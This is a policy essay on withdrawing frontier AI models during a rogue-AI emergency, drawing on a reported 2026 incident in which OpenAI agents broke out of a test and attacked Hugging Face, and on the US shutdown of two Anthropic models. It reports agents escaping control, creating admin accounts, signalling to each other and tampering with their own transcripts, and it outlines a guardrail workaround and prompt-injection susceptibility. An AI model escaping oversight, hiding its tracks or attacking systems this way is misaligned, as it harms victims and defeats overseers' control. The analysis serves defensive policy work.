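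If that is right, defenders need to find the flaws first, and a grounding stops them from looking. How much this matters depends on how long the grounding lasts. A search for unknown flaws can usually wait a few days without harm, but not if the rogue AI is already using a flaw that nobody else has found, because defenders must then identify and repair it during the attack.

Attackers use AI tools too. The security company Sophos found one intruder running a dozen AI agents to test ways of evading the software that monitors office computers for attacks. The agents had built nearly 80 modules for the purpose. Such criminals would ignore a grounding, as a rogue AI would, and they would benefit if it weakened their targets' defenses. A government that grounded models because of one rogue AI would also have to consider the other attackers trying to break into the same systems.

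### What is left without frontier AI

A rogue AI with copies in many countries would be much harder to remove than agents running on OpenAI's own machines. RAND researcher Michael Vermeer considered three drastic responses to that situation in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), and each has serious weaknesses.

One option is an electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear weapon produces when it explodes high above the Earth. The pulse can damage electronics across a wide area. Reaching a rogue AI that was running all over the world would take many such explosions, and nobody could be sure that they would disable the right data centers. The pulses would also damage power grids and other equipment that people need to survive, and a government that saw the launches might think it was under nuclear attack.

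Another option is to shut down the internet, which would keep copies of the rogue AI from communicating or spreading. Engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, so many governments and companies would have to act together to shut it down. Copies already installed on local machines could continue to run, while hospitals, banks and the defenders would lose their connections.

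The last option is specialized tool AI built only to fight the rogue AI. These tools might search for its copies, or spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power it needs. A weak tool might lose to the rogue AI, and a strong one that spread by itself could become a second system that nobody controlled. Developers would also need to build and test these tools before the emergency.

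Vermeer's options partly support the case against a wide grounding. The first two do great harm to the people they are supposed to protect, and the third requires AI. If defenders have no good substitute for AI once a rogue system has spread around the world, they have reason to keep the AI they have. But the specialized tool in the third option need not be a general-purpose frontier model or have anything in common with the rogue AI. The argument shows that defenders need some AI they can trust, and a model under suspicion may not be trustworthy.

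Players in a tabletop game in Washington switched off the AI worldwide and still lost, because a hidden copy had survived. The outcome illustrates the fear behind the case against grounding, that a single surviving copy would face defenders who had given up their own AI. But a game like this reflects what its designers and players believe about AI, and these players may have lost because the game's premise included an AI that could hide well. The result is therefore not evidence that a hidden copy would survive in reality, or that it would win.

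### Schneier's argument for defense

In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier uses the July attack to argue more broadly that attempts to control AI are futile and that policy should turn to defense. Among these attempts he includes export controls, limits on who may use a model, pauses in research and mandatory kill switches. Most of these measures apply in only one country, and most do not reach models that people run on their own computers.

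Schneier also doubts that the leading American companies have much that others lack. An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools and directs its work. He says that smaller open models with better harnesses can match frontier models. For example, he reports that the Czech company Aisle used a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce the vulnerability findings of Anthropic's Mythos. He thinks any technical lead the American companies have is only a few months.

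He concludes from this that restrictions hold back defenders more than attackers. Newer models will attack software that older models wrote, so defenders need the most capable AI available. He wants the US government to promise that it will not ban models with advanced hacking abilities. Otherwise American companies will keep limiting their models, and defenders will turn to Chinese ones, as Hugging Face did.

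Schneier is right that a kill switch cannot reach a copy on somebody else's computer, but his argument is weaker against temporarily grounding related models. He is mainly concerned with people who use AI to attack, and they can switch to another model when a government bans one. A grounding is meant for the case where a defender's own AI may be faulty. Other people's access to capable models does not affect whether that AI would shield an intruder.

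His point about smaller models can also be used against the claim that withdrawal leaves defenders helpless. If an open model with a good harness can do the work of a frontier model, then defenders who lose a frontier model can use the open one too. They would lose time setting it up, but they would not be disarmed. The claim holds only if the withdrawn models can do something important that the remaining ones cannot. Schneier comes closer to this when he says that defenders need the most capable models, but in the case he relies on, Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2, a substitute was enough.

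### What ordinary security could do

The best reply to the case against withdrawal is that much of defense does not need frontier AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argue that known methods of controlling AI agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. By control they mean restrictions outside the model, such as limits on what it can reach, rather than training meant to make it behave well. They see the July events mainly as a security failure and think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do.

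OpenAI's account gives them plenty of support. On June 27, nearly two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool detected something scanning OpenAI's research network for openings. Responders traced the activity to agents taking the ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. OpenAI had also given many of its agents the same credential, which they used to leave messages for one another. OpenAI could have stopped the test in June and issued separate credentials without better AI.

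When OpenAI did respond, it used familiar methods. In the first hours of July 20, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents used to communicate. They later cut off the research systems' outside connections and began rebuilding the machines the agents had broken into. Administrators could take all these steps with every related model switched off.

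Ordinary faults mattered at Hugging Face as well. noze identifies three that turned a limited break-in into a serious one: an internal account that a setup error had given far too much power, a key for creating identity tokens stored where the agents could read it, and a valid network key left within their reach. A company can correct all three without AI. Lee recommends planting fake credentials and systems, because AI agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. Any use of a fake credential reveals an intrusion, so staff do not need a model to pick that warning out of thousands.

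Sophos says it matters "surprisingly little" whether an intruder is an AI or a person. It describes the July attack as loud and notes that existing detection caught it. But Sophos sells detection, so it has an interest in this conclusion. At Hugging Face, the existing detection also included a language model. There is reason to doubt that today's detection will keep working, since one intruder used AI agents to look for ways past security software.

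A larger gap in the reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about preventing an escape, and in the scenario the rogue AI has already escaped. Better controls at the developer would no longer help the AI's victims. The victims' own precautions would still slow it down, but these vary greatly between companies, and an AI that can try thousands of approaches needs only a few careless targets. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), the industry review that Lee helped to write, warns that basic security alone cannot stop autonomous agents.

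Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that it can. They say that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, that attackers may gain an advantage over defenders as agents improve, and that this possibility calls for urgent action. They also admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. Their reassurance rests partly on today's rogue agents being bad at hiding their tracks, which may not last. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports METR's finding that at least a fifth of the agents in the July attack were interested in tampering with their own transcripts.

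Hugging Face's advice to other defenders suggests where AI is hard to replace. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the blogger skybrian, reproduces the company's list of priorities: isolate AI tests strictly, limit which systems trust one another, use credentials that soon expire, block access to the cloud service that hands out machine credentials, and detect attacks by quickly connecting activity across many systems. Engineers can do the first four with existing tools. The last is much harder without AI when an attacker produces thousands of events, which Hugging Face found impractical to reconstruct by hand.

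Grounding would therefore hurt some defenders much more than others. A company that has followed the first four pieces of advice can still lock out an intruder without its models for a few days, although it will take longer to learn what the intruder did. A company that hasn't followed them cannot redesign its network during an attack, and it would depend heavily on AI to distinguish the intruder's activity from everything else in its logs.

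## The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month before the Hugging Face attack, the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in a single day, the closest thing so far to a real grounding. The order followed a report about weak guardrails on Claude Fable 5, but it also covered Claude Mythos 5, a version that selected security teams were using for defense. Those teams lost the model without warning, so the episode offers some evidence of how an abrupt withdrawal harms defenders.

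### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organizations early access to models unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request, sent questions about cybersecurity to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead.

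On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's guardrails. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

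The directive barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals, including those it employed, without a license. It did not order a full shutdown, but Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A grounding order that spared certain users could also end up cutting off everyone if the developer couldn't quickly identify them.

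The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained blocked until he withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and it returned the next day.

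In return, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. The Commerce Department can reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

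### What stayed on

The directive covered only the two new models. Customers could still use Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other products, and the directive did not apply to other companies' models.

Some defenders also kept Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had limited to roughly 200 organizations in Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* cites a Bloomberg report in which two of them, Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, confirmed that they still had access. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the order did not affect its other models. But The Next Web says only that the preview remained available "for some", so it is unclear how many of the 200 kept it.

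Mythos Preview would have been a good substitute. Before the shutdown, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated multi-step cyberattack. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but a team that lost both versions of Mythos could still have used GPT-5.5, which did about as well on that test.

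Defenders who had only Fable 5 lost less than its general abilities suggest. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, a post by the software company Box, repeats Anthropic's launch figures for a test involving vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4 percent of the time, while Fable 5 scored zero because of its classifiers. When a security team asked Fable 5 about a vulnerability, the answer therefore usually came from Opus 4.8, which stayed available. The team did lose Fable 5 for ordinary programming, including repairing code.

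### Why the government acted

Anthropic had held the earlier Mythos back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. With Fable 5, only guardrails kept the public from using those abilities. The day after the order, David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks wanted the restriction lifted as soon as Anthropic had patched the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company.

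iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries would obtain the models. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos, which could have let the group copy some of the model's abilities. Anthropic says the White House did not mention Chinese access when they discussed the guardrails. But concern about foreign access would explain why the order targeted foreign nationals, since an American could have used Amazon's technique just as easily.

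One official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a threat because they did not surpass Mythos. The official said any model at that level would have to go through the administration first, so the government could check whether national security systems were secure enough. This is a defensive argument for withdrawal. If attackers would benefit from a new model sooner than defenders could repair their systems, a delay could help the defenders even though they lose the model too.

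The government has published little evidence for any of this. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on halting AI systems, notes that the directive is unpublished and that officials disclosed no specific national-security finding. On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the order. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, what criteria he would use to restore access, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

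Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and reports that all of them, including its smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing center examined Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's tests were sound, Amazon had found a real gap in the guardrails, but not one that gave users the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous.

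### The defenders' objections

On June 14, a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reported more than 40 signatures that evening, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported nearly 150 about two days later. The signatories included senior security staff at Adobe and Zoom and the chief executive of Sophos. They said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it. They also argued that what Amazon's researchers had done with Fable 5 could be done with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi.

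Those two claims are in tension. If other models are just as useful, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, but it also did little harm to defenders. Zack Korman, a co-founder of an AI security startup, made the same point when he called the letter contradictory, according to SC Media. He added that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing.

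Stamos's own explanation partly resolves the contradiction. He told Axios that Fable 5 and other models could write a proof of concept, which is code showing that a flaw is real, but that only the Mythos models could turn such code into a complete attack that ran by itself. On this account, defenders who lost Mythos 5 lost an important ability, the same one the government feared attackers would obtain. The letter is more persuasive about Fable 5, because the government had less to gain from its withdrawal.

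Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, had read Amazon's report because Anthropic asked for her opinion of it. She describes the experiment in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. When they asked for a security review, Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, after several manual steps, turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

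Moussouris argues that defenders do this every day, since they have to find a flaw, fix it, and check that the fix works. In her view, no developer could block the technique without making the model worse at fixing software. She compares the order to a 2013 change in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. Its new rules on "intrusion software" were so broad that they also covered incident response and reporting flaws. She was one of the experts who spent years negotiating exemptions.

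She turned out to be partly right. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, so a fix was possible. But the company admits that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the restored model was somewhat less useful to defenders than before.

Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was more concerned about how the government made its decision. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he complains that there was no published threshold for switching off a model, no technical finding, and no independent review. He accepts that an export control can gain time, but doubts that the extra time was much use when similar abilities were already appearing in other models.

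Krikorian also gives some of the best figures on how Mythos could help defenders. In one Firefox release, Mozilla fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, and 97 of those flaws had a patch. Krikorian concludes that defenders are short of people to sort and repair flaws. That makes a brief shutdown look less harmful, because maintainers already had about 1,500 known flaws to fix and could use other models to help write the repairs.

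### What the shutdown cost defenders

The only documented loss is access. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two anonymous sources who said parts of the National Security Agency could no longer use Mythos 5. One of them thought the agency might still have earlier versions. But The Economist's defense editor, citing a US official, wrote that the agency's red teams had lost access to Mythos because their permission came through Project Glasswing.

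Those red teams had apparently found the model useful. Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The official said Warner had misunderstood and that the work was part of a test of internal networks. Losing the model could have delayed the discovery of other weaknesses, but neither Defense One nor the official described a specific project that had stopped.

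Other Glasswing members were without Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Those not on the government's June 26 list waited longer, and on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating access for its remaining American and foreign partners. Axios wrote that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies but gave no examples.

Most other claims of harm were predictions. In *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and try new defenses. She expected the order to cut this work short and warned that broad restrictions could slow patching and lead staff to use less transparent workarounds. She spoke within four days of the shutdown, too early to know whether any of this had happened.

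Nobody appears to have published evidence that the shutdown interrupted an investigation, delayed a particular patch or allowed an attack to succeed. Such harm could have gone unreported, because companies rarely reveal these failures and much of the NSA's work is secret. If an attacker later exploits a flaw that defenders missed in June, it will be hard to tell whether Mythos 5 would have found it.

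*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) treats the shutdown as a natural experiment on ordinary programming, because every customer lost Fable 5, whether or not they wanted to stop using it. The study compared changes in how often users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, merged new code into their projects with changes in a control group. It found that better benchmark scores did not lead to more work getting done. Many Fable 5 users had switched to Opus 4.8, so a weaker model seems to have been an adequate replacement for much of what they did.

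That finding provides little evidence about security work, where one important flaw may matter more than hundreds of routine changes. The researchers also caution that switching models may have changed the speed and usage limits of users' tools. They could measure only the combined effect of these changes.

Switching to another model can take work, even if the replacement is adequate. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search for internal tools that called the suspended models indirectly, including tools set to adopt Anthropic's newest model automatically. It also advised them to check whether their contracts or industry rules required a review before they used a different model. A security team might not have time for these checks during an attack.

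### How far the case carries over

The June shutdown shows that the US government can get a model withdrawn quickly without a law designed for that. Barely a day passed between Amazon's first call and the loss of access. But Anthropic controlled every copy of the models, whereas the developer of an escaped AI would not.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had also been available for less than four days, so few security teams could have come to depend on them. Many had used Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview for longer, and grounding Anthropic's whole model family would have removed those too. Customers would then all have had to switch to another company's models at once. The lack of documented harm in June therefore suggests that defenders can cope with a narrow withdrawal, but it is weak evidence about a wide one.

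There was no rogue AI to contain either. Pausing the search for unknown flaws for two or three weeks probably did little harm to most teams, but a team reading logs during an attack could not wait that long.

The case also lacks the strongest reason for grounding related models, which is that they might help an intruder or deceive the teams using them. The government feared that people would misuse Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and nobody suggested that the models themselves might act this way. The experts who signed the open letter wanted back a tool they trusted, and they might have judged differently if Mythos 5 had been related to a model attacking their networks.

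A grounding would probably also be harder to end. In June, Anthropic knew which technique had defeated its guardrails, trained a classifier to block it, and could measure how often the classifier worked. The government still took 18 days to lift the order. After an escape, a developer might not know what fault to look for. Officials would have to either keep the related models off for the weeks or months METR expects a full investigation to take, or restore them before anyone could show they were safe.

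## Where users go when a model is withdrawn

A government can order a developer to withdraw its models, but it has little control over what customers use instead. Some will stop using AI for the task, some will return to an older model from the same developer, and others will switch to another developer. Displacement, the movement of users from a withdrawn model to another one, can make a grounding backfire if the replacement is more dangerous than the withdrawn model.

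### How displacement adds risk

The argument concerns mainly the customers who change developer. The risk they add depends on how many of them there are and on how much riskier their new model is:

added risk = share of users who switch × (risk of the substitute − risk of the withdrawn model)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 companies use the models covered by a grounding order. After the order, 300 stop using AI, 500 fall back on an older model that the order doesn't cover, and 200 switch to a competitor. Each company's chance of a serious AI incident during the emergency would have been 1 percent with the withdrawn model. It is 0.5 percent with the older model and 3 percent with the competitor's. Displacement to the competitor therefore raises the expected number of incidents among those 200 companies from two to six.

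The grounding still reduces the expected number of incidents across the 1,000 companies, from ten to 8.5. Six of those come from the companies that switched and 2.5 from those using the older model. But if the order also covers the older model, and the 500 companies that relied on it switch too, the total rises to 21. A wider order can therefore do more harm than a narrow one, even if every model it covers carries some risk.

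The answer changes again if the escape has revealed a fault that the withdrawn models probably share. If their risk is 4 percent, leaving them on would cause 40 incidents, and even the wide order would prevent almost half of them. A developer's reputation for care before the escape is a poor guide to this risk, because the escape is evidence that something went wrong. The example also leaves out the harm to defenders who lose their tools and treats all incidents as equally bad.

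### What customers did in June 2026

Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 overnight in the June shutdown, so their behavior should give some idea of how many users switch. The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, which routes requests among hundreds of models from different companies. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* used OpenRouter's daily traffic to compare developers' shares of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 percent in the week of June 9, when Fable 5 came out, to 17.6 percent in the week of June 23, while the share of Z.ai's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7 percent. The post concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

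Judging by the post's daily figures, the release of GLM-5.2 explains the timing of GLM's growth better than the shutdown does. GLM did not start from zero. The weekly figures seem to count only GLM-5.2, but an earlier version, GLM-5.1, was processing about 63 billion tokens a day before the shutdown, or between 1 and 2 percent of the total. For three days after Fable 5 disappeared, GLM's traffic was lower than that, at between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day. It jumped to 262 billion on June 16 and 600 billion on June 17, as Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Developers who had lost Fable 5 may have been more willing to try the new model.

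Anthropic's loss also looks smaller when measured from a week earlier, because the week of June 9 included the rush to try Fable 5. Anthropic had 19.1 percent the week before, so its share fell by only 1.5 points between the start and the end of June. Its traffic grew over those weeks, from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion, but OpenRouter's total traffic grew faster. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, lost 4.3 points between the weeks of June 9 and June 23, more than Anthropic did, although nobody had withdrawn its models.

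The post's total is also much lower than OpenRouter's. Hwang, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, cites an OpenRouter figure of 47.1 trillion tokens for the week ending June 15, while the post has about 29 trillion. The post counts only the text that users send to models, not the answers, but that probably explains little of the difference. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that answers made up only about 7 percent of tokens in OpenRouter data collected in early 2025. The post may therefore have missed a lot of traffic, and its shares could be wrong by more than the change it attributes to the shutdown.

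Even complete figures would not show how many customers had moved. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) warns that token counts do not measure users, requests or spending, and that they leave out everything customers buy directly from a developer. Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same work. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM-5.2 needed about 42,000 tokens for a task that took GPT-5.5 16,000, so a customer who switched from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 would appear to be using AI much more.

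### Other reasons for the shift

Chinese models were gaining customers well before the shutdown, mostly because they were cheap. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that a million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week before his article were all Chinese. According to Fortune (2026), American models' share of the platform's traffic fell from roughly 70 percent to about 30 percent in the year to August 2026. An 18-day shutdown of one model could not have caused such a large and gradual decline.

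GLM-5.2 was also a better model than its predecessors. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* recalls an earlier prediction that use of open models would explode once they could program as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. On this view, GLM-5.2 would have attracted many developers in June even if Fable 5 had stayed online. Use of Chinese models had jumped before when no government had forced an American model off the market. *Quantitative Analysis* cites RAND figures showing that their share of the world market rose from 3 to 13 percent within two months of the release of DeepSeek's R1.

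Data from a second service are consistent with this. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers companies that use Vercel to send requests to AI models. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11 percent in April to 29 percent in June, and most of that growth came from DeepSeek. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65 percent in May to 61 percent in June. Losing Fable 5 may have caused the drop, but the share had been about as low in April.

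Fable 5 returned on July 1, and Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel rose to 65.1 percent that month, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. Its share of tokens fell from 32 to 30 percent. If customers had left only because of the shutdown, some of that traffic should have come back. The pattern fits companies sending more of their routine work to cheap models while still paying Anthropic for difficult work. An analyst told Reuters that the move to GLM-5.2 was "partial routing, not overnight replacement."

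Some customers surely did leave Anthropic because of the shutdown, and others may have added a second supplier as a precaution. But nobody can separate them from those who came for the price or the new model, so the June figures do not give the "share who switch" for the formula.

OpenRouter's figures would be a poor estimate for a wide grounding. Its customers are mostly developers who can change models by editing a line of code, and a hospital or a bank would move more slowly. Anthropic's customers could also fall back on Opus 4.8. Fradkin found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, its users came mainly from the previous Claude Sonnet, not competitors' models. He studied a release rather than a withdrawal, but if customers prefer to stay within a model family, many will fall back on an older version when they can. An order covering the whole family would remove that option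 and send more of them to other developers.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A ban in Italy offers a cleaner test because it affected only one country. On March 31, 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until late April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe before and after the ban. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the ban probably caused any difference that appeared after it.

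*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) measured the output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian users' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Over the same period, Italians searched more for tools that hide a user's location and made more use of Tor, a network that can get around national blocks. Many of them seem to have kept using ChatGPT.

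Kreitmeir and Raschky's later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used data on more than 36,000 users and found less dramatic effects. After the ban, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The first paper's drop of half is therefore not a reliable estimate of what people lose when a model is withdrawn. The ban also came when programmers had been using ChatGPT for only four months and did not yet have agents that could do whole tasks.

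The evidence on circumvention is more relevant to grounding, though users would get around a grounding order differently. Italians could get around the ban because OpenAI kept ChatGPT running in other countries. If a developer switches a model off everywhere, hiding one's location doesn't help, and the easiest way around the order is to use another model. The Italian case suggests that within days many people will look for a way to keep working, even if the government tells them not to.

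### Whether the substitutes are less careful

Displacement adds risk only if the substitute is more dangerous than the model it replaces. A September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's center for testing AI, gives some evidence that it could be. When testers used a common method for getting around guardrails, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on.

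The second result matters more for a security team. Weak guardrails help criminals, but they can also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused its requests. An agent that obeys hidden instructions is dangerous to the defenders using it. If a rogue AI left instructions in its victims' logs, a substitute model as easy to redirect as R1-0528 could follow those instructions.

However, these figures are old and come from R1-0528, not GLM-5.2, which a different company, Z.ai, released nine months after the evaluation. CAISI also belongs to a department that promotes American AI abroad, so independent tests are desirable, but the differences it reported are too large to dismiss for that reason alone.

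Developers also differ in how carefully they work, which is separate from how their models behave in tests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had a panel of experts grade companies' safety practices for its *AI Safety Index* of winter 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, as did two American companies, xAI and Meta. By this measure, a customer who left Anthropic for xAI would have moved to a less careful developer, even though both companies are American. The grades depend partly on what companies disclose, so a careful developer that published little could score badly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face seven months later, despite the company's relatively good grade.

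*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) warns against using a model's country of origin to judge whether it is good or bad for security. Sherman accepts that a Chinese model could contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that somebody could exploit later. But a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American ones that had refused to help. He wants policymakers to rely on tests designed by people who do security work, which would be a better basis for choosing a substitute than nationality or a developer's reputation.

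Whether anyone can withdraw the substitute matters more than whether it is Chinese. If a company moves to another hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, its developer can switch that one off too. No developer can switch off an open-weight model that the company runs on its own machines, and Nvidia and other American companies also publish their models' weights. In an open letter described by Cybersecurity Dive, 76 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, defended open-weight models. They said that such models strengthen defense and let customers move easily between providers, but admitted "real and distinct risks" because anyone can modify a model after its release. A grounding that pushed customers toward open-weight models would make the next grounding less effective.

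Some displaced customers will choose a careful developer. Gordon reports that after the June order, Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defenses. The customers most worried about security may also be the most selective about what they use next. If so, the substitutes defenders choose could be less risky on average than overall market figures suggest.

### The shutdown of Japan's reactors

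Other industries have had to decide whether to shut down all machines similar to one that failed. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan took its other reactors out of service, and by May 2012 none was running. Power companies burned more imported fossil fuel instead, and electricity prices rose.

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated the consequences of stopping nuclear production. Electricity prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, so the researchers could compare electricity use and deaths across regions. They found that higher prices led people to use less electricity, which caused more deaths in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities, which held 28 percent of the population. They concluded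 that the decision to stop nuclear production had probably killed more people than the accident.

That comparison is open to question because Japan closed its other reactors to prevent a second accident. The right comparison is with the deaths a second accident might have caused, multiplied by its probability, a number nobody knows. The estimate also omits deaths from the extra air pollution, and including them would make the shutdown look worse.

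Prices may not have been the only reason people used less electricity. The Japanese government also ran campaigns asking people to save power after the shutdown. *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), by Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka, found that deaths rose in places with more demanding targets, especially on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. This supports the broader claim that the shutdown had deadly side effects, but makes it harder to say how many deaths were due to prices alone.

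The Japanese deaths are only partly an example of displacement. People died because they went without heating, so they resemble customers who stop using AI more than those who switch developers. Pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced nuclear power is a closer match, but the estimate excludes it. The cases also differ because the reactors stayed off for years and the dangers of burning coal and gas were well understood, whereas an AI developer in an emergency would know little about the models its customers were moving to. The precedent does support counting the harm from what people do after a shutdown, which officials can easily overlook while they concentrate on the machine that failed.

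### How to limit displacement

A short grounding may end before many customers can switch. Few large organizations could finish the security reviews and contract changes for a new model in three days. Customers who expect the old model back by the end of the week also have good reason to wait.

Many customers have already set up an alternative. Fradkin found that popular applications typically used several models at once, and Vercel reports that about one in eight of its enterprise customers runs an open-weight model in production. For these companies, switching may only mean sending more requests to a supplier they already use. Services such as OpenRouter can redirect requests automatically when a model stops responding.

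*ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of automatic switching services, notes that they pass the latest request to a new provider but do not reconstruct the earlier conversation. In the middle of an investigation, the new model would lack the old one's findings unless the security team's own software supplied the history. So the customers who can switch fastest may get a poor replacement at first, and even a grounding of a few days would move them to another model.

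Governments could also limit displacement by grounding several developers' models together, which would leave customers fewer places to go. This would work best against moves between large hosted models, which a few companies control. It would not stop anyone from running an open-weight model, and customers with no hosted alternative would have more reason to do so. Fewer customers might switch, but those who did could end up using models that are harder to control. Other countries would also need to cooperate, or customers would use a foreign company's service.

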